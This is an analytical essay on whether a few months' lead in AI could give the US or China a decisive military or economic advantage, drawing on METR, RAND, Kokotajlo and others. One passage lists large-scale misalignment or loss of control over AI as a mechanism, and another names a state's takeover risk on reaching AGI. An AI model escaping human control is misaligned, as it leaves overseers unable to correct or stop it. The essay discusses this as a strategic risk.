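Militaries can adopt AI more easily when it works with equipment they already have. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System is speeding up American targeting in Iran, but is much less confident that the US military can soon transform itself with AI, especially in physical autonomous systems. A targeting program can direct missiles already on their launchers, while an autonomous vehicle needs a design, a production line, spare parts and people who know how to fight alongside it.

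Political approval can be quick in an emergency. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, it had fewer than 300 second-rate aircraft. Ding and Dafoe note that three months later Congress approved $640 million to build 22,500 aircraft engines. But permission to use a new weapon may be harder to get than money to build it, especially if a president doubts an AI's untested list of targets, as Lalwani suggests.

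### Why electricity took decades

Ding and Dafoe argue that AI will change military power slowly because it is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine. These technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries, and bring most of their benefits when people adapt other technologies to them. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. They gained much more when they rearranged the factory so that each machine had its own motor, which did not become common in the United States until the 1920s, about four decades after the first practical dynamos.

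Armed forces adopted electricity at a similar pace. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and Britain's fleet had radios by 1900, but Germany did not equip its whole air force with them until 1938. Some of the largest effects were indirect. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914. By the end of the war, cheap electricity was helping its factories make 30,000 a year.

Submarines spread faster than electrical equipment because they were a narrow technology with few uses outside war. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines but fell far behind in electrical equipment because it lacked a large civilian electrical industry. Its military paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, but this wasn't enough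 to close the gap. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its most important military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. A six-month lag in model capability would then matter far less than the size of each side's civilian AI industry. A rival could copy the leader's best model and still use it badly for twenty years, or it could use a slightly worse model much better than the leader uses its own.

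The comparison is limited because it relies on a single technology. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge some evidence that each new general-purpose technology takes less time to raise productivity than the one before. AI may be able to help with its own adoption by redesigning factories and writing training manuals, which electricity could not do. Their timetable also seems too slow for software, given how quickly AI went from finding few usable exploits to finding many in 2026.

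Their theory concerns the combined effect of hundreds of uses, but a single use can arrive much earlier. Russia had one of the weakest electrical industries among the great powers, yet it jammed Japanese radio in 1904, only four years after the British fleet got its first sets. So AI could take decades to transform armed forces as a whole but give one state a dangerous new option within months.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes a similar view. It assumes that AGI already exists or is about to, and argues that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI can do at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes there may be none. A robot that can do a mechanic's job, for instance, adds little if it costs more than the mechanic.

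Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control over the AI
- political effects that follow from the other changes

The mechanisms have very different conversion times. A state could use AGI to spread propaganda almost immediately, because that needs only software and an audience, but economic growth depends on factories, power stations and changes in how thousands of companies work. Loss of control needs no conversion, so the first state to build AGI takes on that risk at once, while it may wait years for most of the economic benefit.

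Stokes also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz similarly questions the assumptions that a country either has AGI or lacks it, and that having it causes an immediate jump in capability. If they are right, a government may not know that its lead has begun until part of it has passed.

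### How far AI could compress the work

The main reply is that AI will build things as well as design them. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job can also operate a robot, so physical automation should follow soon after AGI. Robots could then build factories that make more robots. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, describes a scenario in which a leader produces millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones this way, though it says many frictions could slow the process.

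*The Industrial Explosion* gives the most specific recent estimate, dividing the change into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the whole system of robots and factories can copy itself about once a year with current physical technology. The third relies on nanotechnology, very small machines that assemble materials almost atom by atom.

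If "a few years" means three, output in the first stage doubles about every 11 months. Parts of industry have grown faster than that in wartime. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, according to Denain and Rivière. They think drone production could double every 10 to 16 months after a large jump in demand, even with ordinary people in charge. Growth at this speed across all of industry at once would be new, since wartime governments took workers and materials from civilian production.

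Doubling the number of robots every year would be extremely fast growth for an economy, but it would give a leader only a modest advantage over a rival six months behind on the same path. The leader would have about 41 percent more robots at any moment. That might help win a long war, but is unlikely to be enough to disarm a nuclear power.

Much faster growth would change this. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week, and the natural resources that might limit it. At that rate, a six-month lead is 26 doublings, which would give the leader about 67 million times as many robots as its rival. The calculation mainly shows how much depends on the third stage, which has no industrial precedent. Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether an authoritarian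 state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to build an industry with it.

AI research is probably easier to speed up than industry. Sytsma uses an estimate that automated AI research could make software progress three to six times faster. The table applies a fourfold speed-up to the design work in a hypothetical five-year weapons programme, then adds savings in other parts of the programme. All figures are in months.

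| Step | Today | AI speeds up design fourfold | AI also halves physical steps | Institutions also take half as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, design and software | 24 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Building and testing prototypes | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Factory and materials | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Training and doctrine | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Approval and budgets | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 42 | 30 | 24 |

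Even if AI did the design work instantly, the programme would still take 36 months. Cutting the whole programme to six months, as in the earlier example of a successful strike, would require every step to go ten times faster, including the steps that depend on officers and legislators.

Doing several steps at once could save as much time as better AI would. In the last column, if all the steps after design happened in parallel, the programme would take 12 months instead of 24. The state would then be building a factory for a weapon it had not finished testing, and if the tests went badly, it might have to rebuild the production line. A government that feared losing a war might accept that risk.

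### What fits inside a lag of months

The thresholds that fit most easily are those a state can cross with software, data and weapons it already has. Examples are breaking into a network and finding mobile missile launchers in old satellite images. The technical work might take only weeks, so checking the results and getting permission to act would take up most of the conversion time.

New software for existing equipment, such as a better program for analysing sonar or guiding drones, can also fit. Fielding it takes longer if crews have to learn new tactics, and much longer if officers resist the change, as US Navy officers did with radio.

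New hardware from existing factories is a borderline case. Just converting a plant takes 6 to 10 months, so a six-month lag is too short, but the leader could still succeed if the rival needed another year to respond. Small drones are the best candidates because workshops can start making them before any large factory is ready.

A lead of months is too short to build anything that needs new chip plants, a new class of submarine or thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale estimates that a disarming force would take two to five years, even assuming that AI makes military hardware much cheaper. To finish such a project within months, a state would need robot factories that double far faster than once a year, the rate *The Industrial Explosion* expects from current physical technology.

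A state can get around this by starting early. It could buy satellites, drones and interceptors over ten years for ordinary military purposes, and then cross the threshold with a software update. The rival would have ten years to notice the hardware, but might not know what the hardware could do with better software.

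## Gaps that widen by themselves

When AI progress speeds up, a rival that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in capability, so an advantage that comes from the gap can grow. How large it becomes depends mostly on whether progress speeds up once or keeps speeding up.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying unpublished data on models, computing power and staffing. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a rival six months behind lacks as much progress as Anthropic used to make in about twelve months.

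The estimate is rough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3, which would make a six-month lag equal to about 8 or 18 months of earlier progress. The main measurement, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. This may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

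Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to more complex work. A doubling on benchmarks could therefore mean much less for managing a war economy, which has no clear answer, than for finding a flaw in a program.

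METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI itself. If that is right, a rival should get a similar boost once its own models are as good, and the lag should stay at about six months. But a rival with too few chips to run its models on research might not speed up at all. If the leader doubles its pace today and the rival keeps to the old one, then a year from now the rival will be where the leader was nine months earlier. The lag will seem to have grown by only three months, but the rival will need another 18 months to reach the level the leader has by then. Estimates of the lag usually measure how long ago the leader was at the rival's level, so when the leader has just sped up, they will understate how long the rival needs to reach the leader's current level.

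It is unclear how long the acceleration will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic agrees in its amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, but bases this on the progress it expects, not the progress it has observed.

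### Lead time and the speed of takeoff

Bostrom's 2014 account of DSA compares the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the usual lag between competing projects. For important technologies of the twentieth century, that lag was between a few months and a few years. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before the next one has begun. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none is likely to get far ahead. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

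Comparing the lag between the two sides with the length of the takeoff helps show whether one side will be the only one with superintelligence for a time. If the lag is six months and the takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader would be the only one for more than five months. But the comparison leaves out what the leader could finish in that time, and much of what a state might want to do with superintelligence involves factories and armies as well as software.

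Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a slow takeoff could also lead to a decisive strategic advantage. He reasoned that since the Industrial Revolution, a state 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. His example was Germany in 1939 fighting the whole world of 1910. He guessed that Germany would have had a 400-point advantage on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means about a 91 percent chance of winning.

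No state ever had such a lead. But if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, 30 years of progress would take 0.3 to 3 years. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology projects today. So one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress were gradual and many others were working on the same problems.

The German example is weaker than it looks. Germany in 1939 depended on imports, especially of fuel, that the world of 1910 might not have been able to supply. A state ahead only in AI would also lack Germany's 30 extra years of improvements in engines, steel and chemicals. Its AI companies could be decades ahead by the old measure while its shipyards were no better than anyone else's.

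Another objection is that a project that keeps its discoveries secret may earn less than competitors that sell theirs, and in a fast-growing economy its backers could soon be too poor, relative to everyone else, to keep it ahead. This problem is serious for a small company but less so for a state, which can tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project. Even a company can sell the use of a model without revealing how it works.

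Kokotajlo later described a worse problem in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he admits he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the rival gains 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 that the rival lacks, which puts the leader three years ahead. If the rival's pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year and the leader still has 300 more, the lead shrinks to less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas. If it makes a tenth of the world's discoveries, or 100 a year, accumulating the other 2,700 would take 27 years, even if the rival had no secrets of its own.

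Kokotajlo compares the two projects to cars joining a motorway. If identical cars accelerate up the ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars at once, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks a lot.

The effect on the gap therefore depends on where the faster progress comes from. Progress that Anthropic makes by using its own unreleased models can widen a lead, because rivals get the same boost only when they have equally good models. Published research, and released models that anyone can use for AI research, speed up rivals too. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of the acceleration does not show which of these sources matters more, since a rival might already be using public models that are nearly as good as the leader's private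 ones.

Kokotajlo concludes that the original argument was wrong, though he still thinks a DSA is possible in a slow takeoff. He thinks a single company could probably gain one if it did 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. There is less disagreement about states. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose predictions the 2019 argument took as its starting point, accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He expects this to take less and less time as progress accelerates. He doubted that something as small as a company could do it.

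Kokotajlo has also described what a 20-year lead in military technology might look like. He assumes that AI designs weapons much faster than people do, but only weapons that human engineers could have produced in 20 years. The leading side would have rifles that fire only when they are on target, and swarms of exploding drones that cost $10,000 each, so 1,000 would cost about as much as a tank. It would also be much better at combining data from satellites and other sensors to find the enemy, which Kokotajlo considers more important than all the rest.

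These are nearly all gap advantages. If both sides have the rifles, the fight is fairly even again. A six-month lag contains 20 years of ordinary progress only if progress is 40 times as fast as usual. METR estimates a factor of about two, and that is for AI, not weapons. Reaching 40 would take more than five doublings of the ordinary pace, and the leader would still have to manufacture what its AI had designed.

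### The RAND model

In Kokotajlo's comparison, the time between the two cars either stays the same or shrinks. In an economy it might grow, because a leader can use its extra income to get further ahead. Sytsma's RAND report on decisive economic advantage (DEA) examines this possibility with a mathematical model of two competing blocs. It defines a DEA as a regime in which feedback makes an initial lead widen instead of fade, until the follower can no longer restore the balance in any period that matters. A DEA is purely economic and does not mean that the leader can force the follower to do anything.

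The model follows three gaps. Δ*x* is the gap in the quality of the two blocs' technology, Δ*z* the gap in how widely they use AI, and Δ*h* the gap in hardware such as chips and data centres. All three are natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means that the blocs are equal, 0.5 means that the leader has about 1.65 times as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. The yearly rates of change are

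rate of Δ*x* = φ + λx·Δ*x* + β·min(Δ*z*, Δ*h*)

rate of Δ*z* = ξ + ρ·Δ*x* + λz·Δ*z* − τ·max(Δ*z* − Δ*h*, 0)

rate of Δ*h* = ψ + μ·Δ*y* + λh·Δ*h*

where Δ*y* is the gap in income per person. The table gives the meaning of each coefficient and the range from which Sytsma draws it at random.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, use and hardware | 0 to 1 |
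| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Effect of the gap in use on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

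The head starts last for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade. After that, the other coefficients determine whether the gaps close.

The most important coefficient is λx. If it is negative, the technology gap tends to close as the follower imitates the leader. With λx at −0.14 and no other influences, the gap halves about every five years (0.693 / 0.14), so a 65 percent lead would shrink to 28 percent after five years and 13 percent after ten. If λx is positive, better technology helps the leader improve further, faster than the follower can. At 0.5, the gap doubles every 1.4 years. Because the gap is a logarithm, each doubling squares the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's, so a ratio of 1.65 becomes 2.7, then 7.4, then 55. The leader's technology would be 100 times as good as the follower's after about 4.4 years.

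A gap can also widen when λx is negative. Wide use of AI produces experience that improves the technology (β), and better technology leads to wider use (ρ). Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. If both λx and λz are negative and hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen when

βρ > λxλz.

To see why, suppose the technology gap is Δ*x* and the gap in use is Δ*z*. Better technology widens the gap in use by ρΔ*x* a year, while imitation narrows it by |λz|Δ*z*, so it settles at about Δ*z* = ρΔ*x*/|λz|. This gap in use adds βρΔ*x*/|λz| a year to the technology gap, while imitation of the technology subtracts |λx|Δ*x*. The technology gap therefore grows when βρ is greater than λxλz.

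For example, suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the gaps eventually halve about every seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, and the gaps double about once a year. If β and ρ are both 0.2, the two sides of the condition are equal.

The flywheel also needs hardware. Once the leader is further ahead in using AI than in hardware, it starts to run short of chips and data centres. But a richer leader can build more of both, use AI more widely, improve its technology and become richer still. When hardware is the limit and investment is fast, this loop makes the gaps widen if βμ > λx(λh + μ), provided that λx and λh + μ are both negative. With λx at −0.15, λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, the gaps widen whenever β is above 0.45. A hardware shortage can therefore protect the leader even while slowing it down.

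Something like this loop is visible in the AI industry, where revenue pays for computing power. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading American companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. A follower on the same path six months behind would have had 56 percent of the leader's revenue at the 2024 rate but only 35 percent at the 2026 rate. The figures illustrate how a follower could match the leader's best model and still have much less money for the data centres to run it. However, they don't compare countries, and Chinese companies can reinvest their revenue too.

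The speed of investment affects how soon the leader benefits from better technology. In what Sytsma calls the fast-capital case, investors quickly build the ordinary factories and equipment that better technology makes profitable, so the full technological advantage soon appears as income. In the slow-capital case, the leader gets about 70 percent of the benefit at first and the rest as it accumulates capital. Slow investment gives the follower more time, but if hardware is plentiful, it does not change whether the gaps widen.

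### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The table shows the shares of runs, in percent, for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
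| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

About 20 percent of runs converge whether the head start lasts three months or two years. This is because all the feedback in the model is proportional to the gaps, so small and large gaps grow or shrink at the same percentage rate. But a longer head start lets more runs reach a 100-fold gap within 20 years, because they start closer to it.

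A 100-fold gap would be overwhelming. If the leader invested 10 percent of its income in hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire output for ten years to match one year of that investment. But in the runs where the gap widens without reaching 100-fold, the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years. These runs count as a DEA because the gap is still growing, though many governments would hardly regard them as defeat.

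The 100-fold gaps also take a long time to develop. In the summary published with the report, Sytsma gives a median of 14.5 years when technology does not improve itself and about ten years when it does, though some runs with self-improvement take only three years.

Self-improving technology, meaning a positive λx, was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove the gap in 80 of the other runs, and the development flywheel alone did so in only two. Gaps driven by the flywheel alone are rare because leaders soon reach the hardware limit, after which growth depends on how fast they can build more hardware.

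Sytsma then tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. The stronger one, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's chips and slows its research and data-centre construction. The strong version of this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 11.5 percent of the cases with self-improving technology and 92.8 percent of the cases without it. The milder policy, which limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI, prevented the gap in 0.8 percent of the cases with self-improving technology and 19.3 percent of those without it.

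Strong denial works better if the follower uses it while the gap is still small. It then prevents about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps, even when technology improves itself. It is less clear how a real follower would carry out such a policy. Today it is mostly the leader that imposes export controls on chips. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income per person might have little that the leader needs, unless it controls an essential material or has allies that make the equipment.

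### How much the assumptions decide

The 96 percent figure does not show that self-improving technology is likely, because Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. In 62.5 percent of draws, λx is above zero, which makes technology self-reinforcing. Given the ranges of the other coefficients, the gaps widen in every one of those draws. This choice of range therefore accounts for about four fifths of the widening gaps in the simulations.

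The results are more useful when split by the sign of λx. About 78 percent of the runs with a positive λx reached a 100-fold gap (1,942 of roughly 2,500), compared with between 5 and 6 percent of those with a negative λx (82 of roughly 1,500). Readers can weight these rates by their own estimate of how likely self-reinforcement is. A 10 percent chance of self-reinforcement implies about a 13 percent chance of a 100-fold gap, and a 50 percent chance implies about 42 percent. Sytsma does not offer the simulations as a forecast, but a reader who sees only that about half of all runs ended in a 100-fold gap could easily mistake them for one.

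The upper limit of 0.5 is also poorly supported. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Automated research might make this four times as fast, which adds 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. Sytsma then assumes that only half of this gain matters for technology in general and that the leader keeps only a quarter of that after imitation, which leaves 0.53. The same calculation would give 0.35 if automated research were three times as fast, and 0.88 if it were six times as fast.

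This calculation gives the amount by which the technology gap would grow each year if only the leader had automated research. The equation, however, treats that amount as a fraction of the existing gap. Starting from a 65 percent lead, the technology gap would take about 8.2 years to reach 100-fold if it grew by a constant 0.5 a year, but 4.4 years if it grew at a rate of 0.5 times its current size. The simulations therefore probably exaggerate how quickly large gaps become enormous.

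Another interpretation of λx connects the model to METR's estimate. If a follower takes the same path at a constant lag, the technology gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the pace of progress, so the gap grows at the same percentage rate as the pace. Without the other feedbacks, a λx of 0.5 means the pace of progress doubles every 1.4 years. If the pace stops rising, λx falls to zero and the gap stays the same size.

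By this measure, 0.5 is a plausible value for a year or two, since METR estimates that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in about a year. But λx is constant throughout each 20-year run, so at 0.5, progress would be about 22,000 times as fast at the end as at the beginning. Even at 0.1, the middle of the range, it would be about seven times as fast. Something would very likely slow it down, such as a shortage of electricity or of ideas that are easy to find. Sytsma acknowledges that the constant coefficients are a simplification. If imitation became easier as the gap widened, for instance, the gap could stop growing at some very large size.

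The ranges for β and ρ also make divergence more likely. Sytsma has no data on either parameter and draws both uniformly between zero and one. When λx is negative, about 86 percent of the draws satisfy the flywheel condition. If real companies learn only a little from each additional user, so that β is usually closer to 0.05 than to 0.5, that share would be far lower.

The policy's low success rate partly reflects how weak Sytsma made it. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so a λx of 0.5 falls to 0.44 and the doubling time rises from 1.4 years to 1.6. No policy of that size can stop a gap from widening when λx is well above zero. The 92.8 percent success rate in the other cases comes from only about 80 runs.

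Some assumptions have the opposite effect, or an unclear one. Sytsma treats AGI as a perfect substitute for human labour and assumes that it works reliably. The model has only two blocs, so the follower can't form an alliance or buy chips from a third country, and neither can go to war. In an appendix, Sytsma shows that the gaps can still widen if AGI is an imperfect substitute, but that AI affects income less while people still do much of the work.

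In the model, a small economic lead can become a very large one if a lead in AI keeps making the leader's AI improve faster for many years. Otherwise, reinvestment alone might have the same effect, but only under a narrow set of conditions and usually over more than a decade. The model provides almost no evidence about which case is real. METR's report is better evidence, although it covers one company and about a year.

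### What this means for a lead of months

In RAND's model, the length of a head start mostly affects when a large gap appears. Suppose that λx is 0.5, no other feedback matters, and the leader is 28 percent ahead in technology after six months. It would be 100 times ahead after another 5.8 years. If it had been only 13 percent ahead, which is half the gap on a logarithmic scale, it would have needed 7.2 years. Halving the initial gap only delays the leader by the time the logarithmic gap takes to double. If λx is negative and the other feedbacks are weak, either lead disappears.

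A leader has to complete a disarming strike while its lead lasts, but an economic lead of a few months matters only if it keeps growing for years. During those years the follower can build data centres, find allies and copy whatever works. A follower that arrives half a year late is at a disadvantage, but there is no fixed date after which it can no longer respond.

A widening gap could still take the leader across a threshold, if the leader became much richer than its rival and paid for the forces needed to disarm it. The early lead of six months would only start this process. On the same assumptions, a technological lead of 28 percent would take about 3.7 years to become fivefold, and the military programme would take more years after that.

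The follower's prospects also depend on when progress slows down. If it stays six months behind while the pace of AI progress doubles every year for three years, six months will then contain as much progress as four years did at the start. If the pace then levels off, the gap stays at that size. If progress instead stops because AI has reached some limit, the follower reaches the same limit six months later and the gap in technology closes. The leader then keeps only the advantages it gained from what it built, bought or destroyed while it was ahead.

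## What a rival gains by catching up months later

Catching up usually means matching the quality of the leader's best model, because that is what most tests measure. A rival that does this may still have far fewer chips to run its model on and may not know how to build the next one.

### How long the lag is

Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. This is a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States, since the leading open-weight model is Chinese and the leading closed models are American. But it is of little use for comparing countries when both models come from the same one. Raschka found that on 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than Moonshot's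 Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score on a general index. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. If a developer releases a model every six months, and each one is two months behind on its release date, the developer's lag swings between two and eight months and averages five. An estimate made in the week of a release therefore understates the developer's usual lag.

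Averages avoid this problem. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months; its earlier estimate was three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from METR's data on how long a task models can complete. Sullivan's figure of about six months is a judgement about the two countries, not a measurement of open-weight models.

News reports vary much more. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

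The choice of benchmark accounts for some of the disagreement. In *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong study of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. A likely reason is that developers train, intentionally or not, on the public questions or similar ones. If so, the longer lag is a better guide to how a model would handle an unpublished problem, such as an unfamiliar military network.

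The measured gap also depends on which closed models are used for comparison. In the comments on *How far behind are open models?*, one reader works out that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, was five months behind one group of closed models but eight or nine months behind another that had reached a similar level. Matching models by level is partly guesswork because not every model has been run on every test.

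Once both sides score near the maximum on a benchmark, it also can no longer show whether the leader has improved further. On tests from the time, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?*. General indexes also miss specific weaknesses, such as Kimi K3's in hacking. The model was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out, but Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2 percent on the government cyber tests, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

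Even a good estimate of the lag is hard to project forward. Mozilla calculates that the longest task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag equals a 1.74-fold difference in task length. For open-weight models, it finds a faster doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's averages suggest the opposite trend, so this projection is weak.

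Unreleased models make the true lag even less certain. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader keeps a model private for four months and the rival does so for only one, a public lag of three months means a real lag of six. If the rival keeps its models private for longer than the leader does, the real lag is shorter than the public one. Anthropic observed in May that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping more of their best models private. For a contest between states, the relevant date is when each government can start using the model, which may be before or after its public release.

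### Four ways to catch up

A rival can develop an equal model independently, distil one, download one that somebody has released, or steal one.

| Route | What the rival gets | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent development | A model, with the staff, data and methods that produced it | As many chips as the leader |
| Distillation | A model that imitates the leader's | The leader's unreleased models and methods |
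| Open release | An exact copy, which everyone else can get too | The training data and methods |
| Theft | An exact copy, possibly of an unreleased model | The team and chips that produced it |

Independent development is probably the slowest way to catch up, but it leaves the rival best able to build the next model. It also depends most on chips. Anthropic argues that better algorithms cannot make up for a chip shortage, because finding them takes many experiments, which also need chips.

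Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is cheaper than developing one independently because the leader has already done much of the work. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from its models and those of other American developers. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that lets a company avoid investing in its own data pipelines. But a company without good data pipelines will have trouble when it loses access to the leader's outputs.

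Safeguards against distillation may already be slowing rivals. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. An unnamed source said the model was late partly because American developers had improved these safeguards. A rival also cannot distill a model that the leader uses only internally, so a rival that relies on distillation will tend to stay behind.

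Open release helps countries without a leading AI developer. Russia, for example, could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and be about three months behind the frontier on Raschka's index without training anything. Making a successor would be much harder. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

Stealing the leader's weights is the fastest way to catch up, and it can give the rival a model that the leader has not released. But the rival starts to fall behind again as soon as the leader improves its model. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. Stolen weights would reflect that feedback only up to the day of the theft.

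Stolen weights don't come with people who know how to work with them. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding describes an experiment in which a small OpenAI team built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, and their main job became designing the AI's working environment. A rival's engineers would have to learn similar lessons, and its army would have to learn many more.

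However the rival catches up, it does not recover the months it spent behind or acquire any weapons and networks the leader built during them.

### An equal model with a tenth of the copies

Suppose the rival steals the leader's best model on the day the leader finishes training it. The leader has enough chips to run a million copies at once, and the rival has enough for 100,000. Both sides' copies work equally well and at the same speed.

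How much the shortage matters depends on how much work a job involves and how far a state can divide it among copies. Some steps have to wait for others, so every job takes a minimum time, no matter how many copies work on it. In this invented example, each side puts all its copies on one job, and a copy-day is the work one copy does in a day.

| Job | Work in copy-days | Shortest possible time | Leader needs | Rival needs |
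|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into one network | 50,000 | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Check all of a country's vital software for flaws | 5 million | 5 days | 5 days | 50 days |
| Design and simulate a new generation of weapons | 300 million | 60 days | 300 days | 3,000 days |

The rival can break into a network as quickly as the leader, because the leader's other copies don't speed up the work. But the rival needs 45 days longer to check its own software, so it takes longer to respond and the leader has a longer window. It would finish designing its weapons more than seven years after the leader.

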